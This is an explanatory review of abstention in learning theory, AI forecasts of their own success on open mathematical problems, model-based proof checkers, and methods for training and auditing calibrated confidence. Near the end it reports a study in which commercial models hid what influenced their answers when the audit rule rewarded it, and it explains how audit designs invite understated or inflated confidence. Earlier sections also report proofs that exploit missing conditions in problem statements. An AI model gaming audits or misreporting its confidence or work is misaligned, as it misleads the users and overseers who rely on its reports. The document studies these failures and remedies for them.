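A system that learns from examples has to learn both what to answer and where its answers are unreliable. Jiang studies how much the option of abstaining helps it learn. The learner starts with a *class* of possible rules, one of which is correct. Each rule answers yes or no to every question. The learner sees $n$ random questions with their correct answers, and then answers or abstains on a new question from the same source.

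Jiang defines the learner's *risk* as how far its expected score falls below a perfect 1. An abstention adds 1 to the shortfall, and an error adds $K = 1/(1-t)$. The *abstention gain* compares the lowest risk a learner can guarantee without abstaining to the lowest it can guarantee when allowed to abstain. Both guarantees must hold whichever rule is correct and wherever the questions come from.

When the threshold $t$ is at most 1/2, the gain is exactly 1, so abstaining does not help. A learner could replace every abstention with a coin flip, whose average penalty of $K/2$ is at most 1 at these thresholds. For higher thresholds, the same substitution shows that the gain is at most $K/2$, which is 2 for a threshold of 0.75 and 5 for 0.9. How close the gain comes to that limit depends on the class of rules, and two measures of the class help to explain why.

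- The **VC dimension** is the size of the largest set of questions for which the class contains every possible combination of answers.
- The **star number** is the size of the largest set of questions for which the class contains some central rule and, for each question in the set, another rule that differs from the central one only on that question (within the set).

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the class contains every rule that outputs "yes" for at most one of them. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule outputs "yes" for two questions. Its star number is 1,000, because changing the output of the always-"no" rule on any one question gives another rule in the class. If the class instead contains every possible rule for the 1,000 questions, both numbers are 1,000.

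Given enough examples, the VC dimension divided by $n$ determines the risk up to a constant factor when the threshold is at most 1/2. In the limit where no errors are allowed, the star number replaces the VC dimension. Jiang proves that, with enough examples, the risk between these extremes depends on a quantity between half the VC dimension and the star number. This quantity can change with the number of examples, and no fixed measure of a class can replace it without losing accuracy at high thresholds.

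If every rule is possible, as with unrelated facts such as birthdays, a learner can't infer unseen answers from the ones it has seen. In the worst case, each unseen answer is like a coin flip, so abstaining loses 1 point while guessing loses $K/2$ on average, and the gain is as large as it can be. If at most one answer is "yes", guessing "no" is nearly always right, and a learner that abstained on every unseen question would lose a point each time to avoid a rare error. For this class, the gain is less than 2 at a threshold of 0.9 with at least nine examples.

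| Class of rules | Gain from abstaining as $K$ grows |
|---|---|
| Every possible rule | $K/2$ |
| "Yes" above some cutoff on a number line | Proportional to $K$ |
| Copy one of many yes-or-no features | Proportional to log $K$, with enough features and examples |
| "Yes" between two cutoffs | Below a fixed limit, with enough examples |

With a single cutoff, the only doubtful questions are those between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". After 99 examples, that gap contains at most 2% of new questions on average. At a threshold of 0.9, abstaining on them loses 0.02 points per question overall, while guessing and getting half of them wrong loses 0.1. With two cutoffs, a learner that has seen only "no" cannot rule out a short run of "yes" answers in any gap between its examples. It would have to abstain almost everywhere to be safe, so it usually does better by answering "no".

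These results concern the number of examples a learner needs, not its computing time. Jiang's learners have unlimited computing time, and the general method requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem that can be very large. If the class contains only one rule, the learner already knows which rule is correct, and its risk is 0 without any examples. This is the case for the question "Does this formula have a solution?", where the rule is completely known and the only difficulty is applying it. Jiang's theorem therefore puts no limit on how well a learner can answer this question, even where no known efficient algorithm can prove the answer.

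## How well AI models know what they can solve

The rules for answering, abstaining and checking all depend on the stated probability being calibrated. Research mathematics is a demanding test of calibration because the problems have definite answers, but experts may need days to check a proposed proof. In 2026, several groups measured how well AI systems forecast their own success on such problems, and how often the systems were right when they could decline to answer.

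### Forecasts for 100 open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes using differential equations. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model was to include only conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. On 12 August it gave each conjecture a probability between 50% and 99%. Copies of the same model then worked on all 100 until 1 September, with access to the literature, computer algebra and other copies acting as reviewers.

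Unlike the confidence reports in earlier sections, these forecasts came before the attempt and were about whether the model would find a solution, not whether a particular answer was right.

Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. The researchers' wording of the other two left out a condition, and the model's answers depended on the omission. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

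| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The model was far too confident in every band, but its forecasts ranked the conjectures somewhat better than chance. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. Pursuing only the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more would have found 4 of the 9 solutions, compared with an average of about 1.8 for 17 picked at random.

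The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Murphy's split of the score, calculated from the figures in the table, gives a calibration error of about 0.267 and a resolution of only about 0.010. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its band would remove the calibration error and lower the score to about 0.083, but that is only slightly better than the 0.093 for saying 10.3% for every conjecture. Randomly sorting the 87 conjectures into bands of the same sizes would give an average resolution of about 0.004, so part of the 0.010 may be luck.

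There are other reasons to be careful about the ranking. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely related conjectures. The model solved only one of the moderately well-known conjectures, and it had given that one 50%, the lowest forecast allowed. Khaitan and colleagues also don't say how much effort went into each conjecture. If the model worked harder on those it had rated highly, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

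The overconfidence is much better established, although the request for exactly 100 conjectures may have added to it. If the model could find only 30 that deserved a 50% chance, it could fill the list only by inflating its forecasts for the rest. That might explain the large group just above 50%, but it is a less natural explanation for the 80–89% band, where the model solved 3 of 8. Looking only at forecasts above 50% would not by itself create overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster's high forecasts are still calibrated.

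Khaitan and colleagues trace many of the failures to the model treating a plausible reduction as a proof. For example, the model gave one conjecture 85% and reduced it to the signs of two explicit quantities, but could not determine those signs.

The same system was much more reliable at identifying what it had solved after it had tried. Of the 92 conjectures still open at the time of the forecasts, it claimed to have settled only 11 and reported at most partial progress on the rest. Nine of the 11 answers addressed the intended question, and the other two exploited missing conditions. All 11 have Lean certificates, but many of the certificates for the nine solutions assume some geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library does not yet cover them.

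### Aletheia's missing answers

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians began First Proof, a series of tests made up of questions from their own research whose solutions they had not published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's Aletheia did on the first ten questions. One part of Aletheia writes proofs and another checks them, and the system can return "No solution found".

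The team ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. Both answered the same six problems. On the other four, they either reported no solution or ran out of time. At least two academic mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, assessed each problem. A majority of the experts judged that Aletheia had solved each of the six. They were unanimous on five, and five out of seven accepted the proof for problem 8.

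For that result, the team used its own expertise to choose the better of the two versions' answers to each problem. Version A alone was right on four of its six answers and version B on five. Version A's proof of problem 7 contained a critical error, its proof of problem 8 was inadequate, and version B misread problem 5. A final automatic review passed all three answers but blocked a wrong answer to problem 3.

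OpenAI tried the same ten problems with an internal model and published an attempt at every one. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five attempts were probably correct. It had also believed its proof of problem 2 until the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis changed its mind. The five include problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia gave no answer.

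An earlier version of Aletheia had a much lower yield on problems with no known solution. In December 2025 its developers ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. Experts graded 200 of its candidate answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13, or 6.5% of the graded answers, addressed the question Erdős had intended. Feng and colleagues regard the First Proof result as a sign of improved accuracy, and they had improved both the model and the software around it. The problems also differed, since every First Proof question had a proof of about five pages or less.

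### Language models as proof checkers

The mix of problems matters because a checker that makes mistakes becomes less useful as correct proofs become rarer. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with human graders on proofs of olympiad-level problems. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. It ranged from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those models are several generations old, so current ones may well do better.

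Suppose a checker accepts 87.7% of correct proofs and rejects 87.7% of flawed ones. If half the proofs it receives are correct, 87.7% of those it accepts are correct, but if only one in 50 is correct, that share falls to about 13%. A checker that looks reliable on olympiad problems could therefore accept mostly wrong proofs on open problems, as happened with the Erdős questions.

Naik and colleagues describe two common ways a model accepts a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty reasoning and judge it sound, or it may fill in a missing argument without reporting the gap. The wording of the prompt also matters. A prompt that required strict step-by-step grading made models reject many correct proofs and lowered the balanced accuracy of one version of GPT-5.2 by about 27 points. Requiring at least eight favourable verdicts out of 12, collected with eight different prompts, improved the smaller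 models by up to 9.1 points.

Errors in research proofs can be even harder to detect. Version A's flawed proof of problem 7 applied a rule about Euler characteristics (numbers that summarise the shape of a space) without establishing a finiteness condition that the rule requires. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this proof to test a checker based on GPT-5.4. The researchers first cut the proof down to one argument and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, because the checker might otherwise have objected to its absence and overlooked the real error.

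The checker in QED, an open-source system, has the best record of any model-based checker here. It sees only the problem and the finished proof, so the reasoning behind the proof cannot influence its verdict. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 18 research projects from seven mathematicians, who knew of no existing solutions. It solved five. In the runs where GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, the checker accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and the mathematicians who proposed the problems accepted all 17.

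QED solved only five projects, so several of the 17 proofs probably concern the same problem, which makes them weaker evidence than 17 proofs of unrelated results would be. The record of no errors also doesn't show how many of the 197 proofs the checker rejected were correct.

The developers of ProofCouncil, an academic system led from ETH Zurich, describe mistakes of both kinds. In ProofCouncil, one model writes and revises a proof while another criticises it. If the critic is satisfied, a fresh copy with no memory of earlier drafts has to accept the proof too. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, entered it in the second round of First Proof, where it produced nine proofs and the referees accepted six, with at most minor revisions. (On the tenth problem, repeated connection errors stopped it from producing anything.)

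On problem 10, the critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted an incomplete proof seven times, and fresh critics rejected it every time. On problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because a key claim had no support in the cited papers. On problem 3, the critic rejected every draft, but ProofCouncil submitted the final version anyway, and the referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. If ProofCouncil had withheld every proof its critic rejected, it would have lost that correct answer and still submitted the wrong one on problem 8.

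Schmitt and colleagues later showed the faulty proof of problem 8 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The model identified roughly the right weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing the human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. Someone with a new problem has no human solution or referees' reports to show the model.

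In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 human experts graded 39 proofs from four systems without knowing which system had written each one, and found a similar pattern across the second round as a whole. The proofs tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, so the parts that most needed checking were often the least explicit. For a hard step, a proof sometimes just referred to "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the result.

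ProofCouncil's second-round entry cost about \$350 per problem. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, its main underlying model, cost about \$12 and solved four of the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered. In a separate trial on 30 open problems from researchers, ProofCouncil cost about \$213 per problem. The researchers reviewed 21 results and judged five to be complete solutions and two to be promising. Eight others contained useful partial progress, four contained little, and two solved easier versions of the problem. No reviewer found a mathematical error in a claimed solution, so the main danger was misreading the question.

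### A penalty for wrong answers

The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, introduced negative marks to test whether systems would withhold bad answers (First Proof, 2026). Referees scored each submission for correctness from −1 to 1, and a missing answer scored 0. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a correct one gains a full point, submitting a proof improves the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct.

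*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, counting a score of 0.5 or more as correct.

| System | Submitted | Correct | Share of submissions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Only Siege, Anthropic's entry based on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld any answers, yet a smaller share of its submissions was correct than of ProofCouncil's or GPT-6 Astra's. The results don't show whether Siege chose well, because that depends on how the five proofs it withheld would have scored. First Proof reports major errors in every submission from Humanize, which is based on the open-weight model Kimi K3, so Humanize would have done better to submit nothing.

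The test also shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. ProofCouncil had moved to newer models, mainly versions of GPT-6 Astra, and its total cost for ten problems fell from about \$3,200 to \$1,888. It got two more correct answers than GPT-6 Astra alone, which cost \$36, so each additional correct answer cost more than \$900. That extra expense may still be small compared with the cost of the time experts would spend on two wrong proofs.

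### Conjectures drawn at random

Most reports of AI systems solving open problems start from the successes, which makes it hard to estimate a success rate. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead chose 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each, after using AI models to filter out conjectures that seemed already settled. A model could return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Unresolved conjectures went to a second and then a third model, along with the earlier attempts.

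| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed solutions | Approximate median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | \$0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | \$0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | \$1.71 |

The models proposed solutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures, 70 of them counterexamples and 55 proofs. New copies of each model then reviewed that model's solutions, and 84% passed. Experts did not check the solutions, and a copy may well miss the same errors as the original, so the 84% pass rate measures agreement between copies of a model more than correctness.

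Many counterexamples also seemed to miss the point of the conjecture. One was the trivial group, which has only one element, and another was a graph with a single point. The people who posed the conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases but didn't say so. The models often added a paragraph stating that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggesting conditions that would rule it out. A count of proposed solutions omits this information, which is useful to a reader.

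The proposed solution rate of 62.5% in the random sample is not comparable with the 10.3% in geometric analysis, where the model had chosen conjectures it expected to solve. For the latter, Khaitan and colleagues counted only solutions with a Lean certificate that answered the intended question, and their problems came from a single specialised field. The random sample included newly published conjectures that perhaps nobody had seriously tried to refute.

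The three passes together cost roughly \$3 for a typical conjecture. Paying an expert to spend even one hour checking each of the 125 proposed solutions would probably cost far more than producing them did, and an hour is rarely enough to check a research proof.

### Certify or decline

Researchers can measure exactly how much a checker gains and loses when questions have known answers. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) did this for Theoria, a system that rewrites an answer as a series of small steps and has language models judge each one. Theoria certifies the answer if every step passes and otherwise declines to. The tests used fairly small open-weight models on 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA set, 30 problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, and 100 easier mathematics problems.

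With the strongest configuration, the solver's first answer to the science questions was right 56.3% of the time. Theoria certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were right, a gain of 31 percentage points. On the AIME problems, accuracy rose by 46 points, from 48.9% to 94.7%, but Theoria answered in only 21% of attempts. On the easier problems, where the solver was already right more than 90% of the time, certification raised accuracy by at most 5 points, and Theoria withheld 13% to 27% of answers.

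Declining also removed correct answers. About 31% of all attempts at the science questions ended in a certified correct answer, compared with 56% when the solver answered everything. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, certification is better when the confidence threshold is above about 0.4.

A much simpler method, *self-consistency*, did almost as well. It runs the solver on the same question several times and accepts the most common answer only if enough attempts reach it. Eight attempts produce about as much text as one run of Theoria.

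| Method, on the science questions | Answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's first answer | 100% | 56.3% |
| Theoria | 35% | 87.6% |
| Agreement among 8 attempts | 35% | 82.9% |
| Agreement among 30 attempts | 41% | 92.7% |

The difference between Theoria and eight attempts is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the data do not show which is better. Thirty attempts did better than Theoria on both measures but used about 57% more input and output text in total. Self-consistency is harder to apply to research problems because it needs a short answer that a program can compare, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common.

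Many of Theoria's missing answers resulted from failures in the program rather than doubt. In the strongest configuration, 90 attempts at AIME problems produced 19 certified answers, 2 recorded refusals and 69 technical failures. In a separate run on 100 problems, 88 finished without a technical error, but 52 of those ended because the system could not write the answer in the required form, so no judge saw it. A better program might recover many of these answers with the same judges.

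A correct final answer can also rest on bad reasoning. Gupta and colleagues used outside language models to review the certified arguments for the science questions without showing them the correct answers. The reviewers accepted between 61% and 68% of the arguments, although 87.6% of the final answers were right. The reviewers' mistakes may explain some of the difference, since no human expert checked their judgments. Bad reasoning matters most in research mathematics, where mathematicians need the argument itself.

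Users can judge Theoria's certified answers partly by whether it had to add a convention, such as a choice of units, before certifying the argument. Of the 54 certified answers that needed no added convention, 52 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. A user who accepted only the first group would have been right 96% of the time, but would have received an answer in only 18% of attempts.

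### Errorless, error-prone or neither

Systems that search for Lean proofs come closest to the errorless heuristics of complexity theory. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It left the rest unanswered, and nobody has shown that running it for longer would make its abstentions as rare as an errorless scheme requires.

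A certificate can also be for a different question from the one intended, as with the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. In the geometric analysis study, two answers exploited missing conditions, and both passed an automatic comparison of the formal and informal statements.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 results it released in October 2026, a rate of roughly 9%. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42% of the results. Readers can at least see from the labels which arguments still need a full check. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others.

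Aletheia, QED and Theoria use language models as checkers, so they are better described as error-prone solvers with a filter. They don't fit the formal definition of an error-prone heuristic either, because under that definition a missing answer counts as a failure. Theoria gave no answer in 65% of its attempts at the science questions, and Aletheia gave none to four of its ten problems.

The difference between a proof-checking program such as Lean and a fallible filter grows as a system makes more attempts. Lean accepts only correct proofs, but when a language model is the checker, each attempt is another chance for a wrong proof to pass. If a problem is beyond the system's ability and each wrong proof has an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted in 128 attempts is about 72%.

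Repeated checks can reduce this risk. In one set-up in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a system for olympiad problems writes 128 proofs per round and checks each one 64 times with the same model. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks produce a usable verdict and every usable verdict is favourable. If the checks were independent, an error that each check had a 90% chance of missing would get past 60 checks only about 0.2% of the time. But repeating the check does not help with errors that the model consistently misses.

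If no proof has passed after eight rounds, this system submits the highest-ranked one. That makes sense in a competition where a wrong answer is not penalized. However, anyone who receives the proof without its scores cannot tell that it failed the test.

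## Training and auditing confidence when few answers can be checked

Developers teach language models mathematics and programming mainly by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, whatever confidence the model expresses, so the reward does not discourage confident errors. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this way. Its average confidence on AIME competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, although it solved fewer than half of them.

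### A reward for the stated probability

A model can also state a probability $p$ after each answer and receive a reward that depends on it. In a method called RLCR, the reward is

$$v-(p-v)^2,$$

the score that Wu and colleagues derived by averaging over all confidence thresholds ($v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). An honest report earns the most, and it earns more when the answer is likelier to be right, so in theory the extra term should not make the answers worse.

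Training a model for calibration as well as correctness often lowers its accuracy in practice. RLCR gives a single reward for the reasoning and the stated probability together. A right answer earns 0.75 with 50% confidence and 0.99 with 90% confidence, so training favours the reasoning that happened to come with the higher number. Ma and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers, because making those answers more likely also raises its confidence, which is already too high. On the 2024 AIME problems, a model trained with RLCR solved 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for one trained on correctness alone.

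Their own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence statement only for calibration. The target for the stated confidence combines whether this attempt was right with the fraction of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were right, which varies less than a single outcome. Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO solved 60.8%, about the same as training on correctness alone (60.4%) and more than RLCR (56.5%). Its average calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 before training and 0.139 for RLCR, so its advantage over RLCR was mostly in accuracy.

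DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, which is questionable because this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets 70% of its attempts at a problem right but cannot tell which, and the target gives equal weight to whether the attempt is right and to the group's accuracy. The target is then 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. Reporting 0.70 misses the target by 0.21 on average, while reporting 0.85 misses it by only 0.15, so the reward favours overconfidence. Penalising the squared difference instead would favour reporting 0.70.

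### Reports that collapse to a few values

A model that writes its confidence as text tends to use the same few numbers for right and wrong answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits how users can filter answers by confidence, because they can only set a threshold between two numbers the model uses. On mathematics problems, RLCR allowed 15 different thresholds and DCPO allowed 22. On programming problems, DCPO gave its highest confidence value to half of its answers, so no threshold could pick out the best quarter.

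Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why reinforcement learning does not spread the numbers out. The three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50% before this training began, and the training can only reward numbers that a model tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states a particular value, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The strength with which training pushes the model towards that value is

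$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If a model states 20% confidence only once in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, training pushes it towards that value 500 times more weakly than towards an equally good value it states half the time, even if 20% is exactly right. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

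Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model first attempts each problem 50 times. Each attempt's confidence target is the average of its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the 50 attempts that were right. The model then trains on an equal number of examples for each target value. It learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the right ones. With this stage added, RLCR's calibration error on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and its accuracy rose slightly.

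Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next *token*, a short piece of text, and then picking one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens for high and low confidence and compares their probabilities at a fixed point after the answer:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

If the model gives a probability of 6% to "high" and 2% to "low", its confidence is 6/(6+2), or 75%. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can directly reduce its squared distance from a target, without relying on the model to write a better number by chance. With CREDO, the model also learns more from answers whose result was far from its confidence, such as confident errors.

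The table compares one training run of each method on mathematics problems. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 44.0% | 0.474 | 64% |
| Correctness only | 71.7% | 0.174 | 82% |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 84% |
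| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 85% |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 93% |

CREDO did best on every measure and allowed 372 thresholds. Reading a continuous number from a model without training that number is not enough. Fan and colleagues also computed an average from the probabilities of the digits that the other models were about to write. This improved the ranking, but the calibration error stayed well above CREDO's.

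Like DCPO's, CREDO's target mixes the result of an attempt with the group's success rate, which biases reported confidence towards the model's success rate on the problem. With eight attempts and equal weights, the report that minimises the squared error is 56.25% of the way from that rate to the true chance that the attempt is right. If a model solves a problem half the time, but its reasoning shows that one attempt is 90% likely to be right, it learns to report about 72.5% for that attempt. Fan and colleagues accept this bias because the mixed target varies less.

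Comparisons between these methods are not consistent across studies. In the table, DCPO is less well calibrated than RLCR and even than training on correctness alone, but Ma and colleagues found the opposite with the same base model. Wang and colleagues found DCPO slightly better than RLCR on mathematics and slightly worse on other subjects. Each group ran the rival methods itself, on models far smaller than the leading ones. Two of the groups independently observed the collapse to a few values, so it is better established than the size of any improvement.

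### From checkable questions to costly ones

All of these rewards need a program that can check whether each attempt was right. DCPO and CREDO check eight attempts at every problem, and CalibSFT checks 50. Nobody can do this for research conjectures, so developers have to train confidence on questions whose answers are easy to check and hope that it carries over to questions whose answers are hard to check.

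One reason to doubt this is the *hard–easy effect*, which psychologists first described in people. Overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the effect in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025, whose average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. To vary only the difficulty, they asked the models to guess the age at which someone of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also gave the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables gave the real chance. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the real chance was 92.0%.

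The effect appears whenever confidence follows difficulty less closely than accuracy does. Models that reason before answering were much less affected. Their confidence correlated with the real chance at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Still, the much newer model fits the same pattern, since it predicted it would solve 62% of the open conjectures in geometric analysis and solved 10%.

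Confidence training reduces the loss of calibration on harder problems but does not eliminate it. A model trained with DCPO had a calibration error of 0.049 on MATH-500, where it solved 90% of the problems, and 0.188 on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 42%. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

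A change of subject can do as much damage. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics and then tested them on eight other question sets, including trivia and reading comprehension. Accuracy fell from about 65% to about 44%, so the new questions were harder as well as different.

| Training on mathematics | Calibration error on mathematics | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
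| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 |

The loss also depends on which subject is used for training and which for testing. In Fan and colleagues' tests on programming problems, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.075 after training on programming and 0.228 after training on mathematics. On mathematics problems, the error was similar after training on either subject (0.159 and 0.170).

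*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry between easy and hard problems. A correction fitted on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but one fitted on GSMHard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K. A likely reason is that hard problems need a larger correction in the same direction, so a correction fitted on easy problems is too small for them but still helps, while one fitted on hard problems overshoots on easy ones.

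Systems that learn to withhold doubtful answers face the same difficulty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports that a separate filter let the model Qwen3-14B answer more trivia questions with a lower error rate, but the tests did not show that abstention was reliable across different sets of questions.

The hard questions in all these tests had known answers, so the tests are only indirect evidence about questions whose answers are impractical to check. Part of the problem is that a model's success rate may differ between the two. Suppose a model learned to report confidence on problems where it was right half the time, and it now reports 70%. The evidence behind that report raises the odds of a right answer from 1:1 to 7:3. If only a tenth of the model's answers to hard-to-check questions are right, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 7:27, which is a probability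 of about 21%. This correction assumes that right answers look the same in both sets of questions, and that wrong answers do too. It also requires the success rate on the hard-to-check questions, which someone can learn only by checking some of them.

### Random audits

An *audit* is a full check of an answer chosen from many. If an auditor checks each answer with the same probability, say 5%, and applies a proper scoring rule to those it checks, the expected score is 5% of what it would be if the auditor checked everything. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that multiplying a strictly proper score by a positive constant leaves it strictly proper, so the best report stays the same. A developer could therefore reward calibrated reports on research problems while checking only one proof in 20.

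An auditor may prefer to check confident answers more often, since users are more likely to rely on them. This gives the system an incentive to understate its confidence. The table shows a system that is 92% sure of an answer and receives a Brier penalty if the auditor checks it. The auditor checks half of all answers with a reported confidence of at least 90%, and 5% of the rest.

| Report | Chance of an audit | Penalty if audited | Expected penalty | Expected penalty with weights |
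|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 50% | 0.0736 | 0.0368 | 0.0736 |
| 89% | 5% | 0.0745 | 0.0037 | 0.0745 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.046 | 0.92 |

The system avoids nine-tenths of its expected penalty by reporting 89%. The auditor can remove this incentive by dividing each score by the probability of the audit that produced it. A score from an audit that had a 5% chance is then multiplied by 20, and one from an audit that had a 50% chance is multiplied by 2, which makes 92% the best report again. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that such weights keep a score strictly proper even when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the forecast, as long as that chance is never zero.

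*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same incentive in a related task. Language models reported how much each part of a question had influenced their answer, and an auditor tested some of these reports by changing that part. If the auditor mostly tests the parts that a model calls important, the model does best by calling nothing important. When the researchers told five commercial models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between reporting truthfully and hiding what had influenced their answers, depending on the audit rule.

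Zhang and colleagues recommend giving every part a minimum chance of an audit, regardless of the reported confidence. They prove that truthful reporting then does better than suppressing everything. This matches the table, where 92% has a lower expected penalty than 0%. However, a minimum without weights can still reward a small understatement, such as 89%.

Weighting makes the scores more variable. According to *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the variance is inversely proportional to the audit rate. If 1,000 answers all deserve a score of 0.9 and each has a 5% chance of an audit, the auditor expects 50 audits and gives each audited score a weight of 20. If 60 answers happen to be audited, the weighted average is 60 × 20 × 0.9 / 1,000 = 1.08, although no answer can score above 1. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) instead divides by the sum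 of the weights in the sample, which gives 0.9 here. This method is slightly biased in general but varies less.

Audits may also fail to prevent exaggeration if reporting high confidence brings some other benefit, such as getting an answer accepted. Under the Brier score, overstating confidence by $d$ increases the penalty by only $d^2$ on average. Raising an honest report of 88% to 90% to clear a threshold adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty, so exaggerating is beneficial whenever the gain from acceptance is larger than that.

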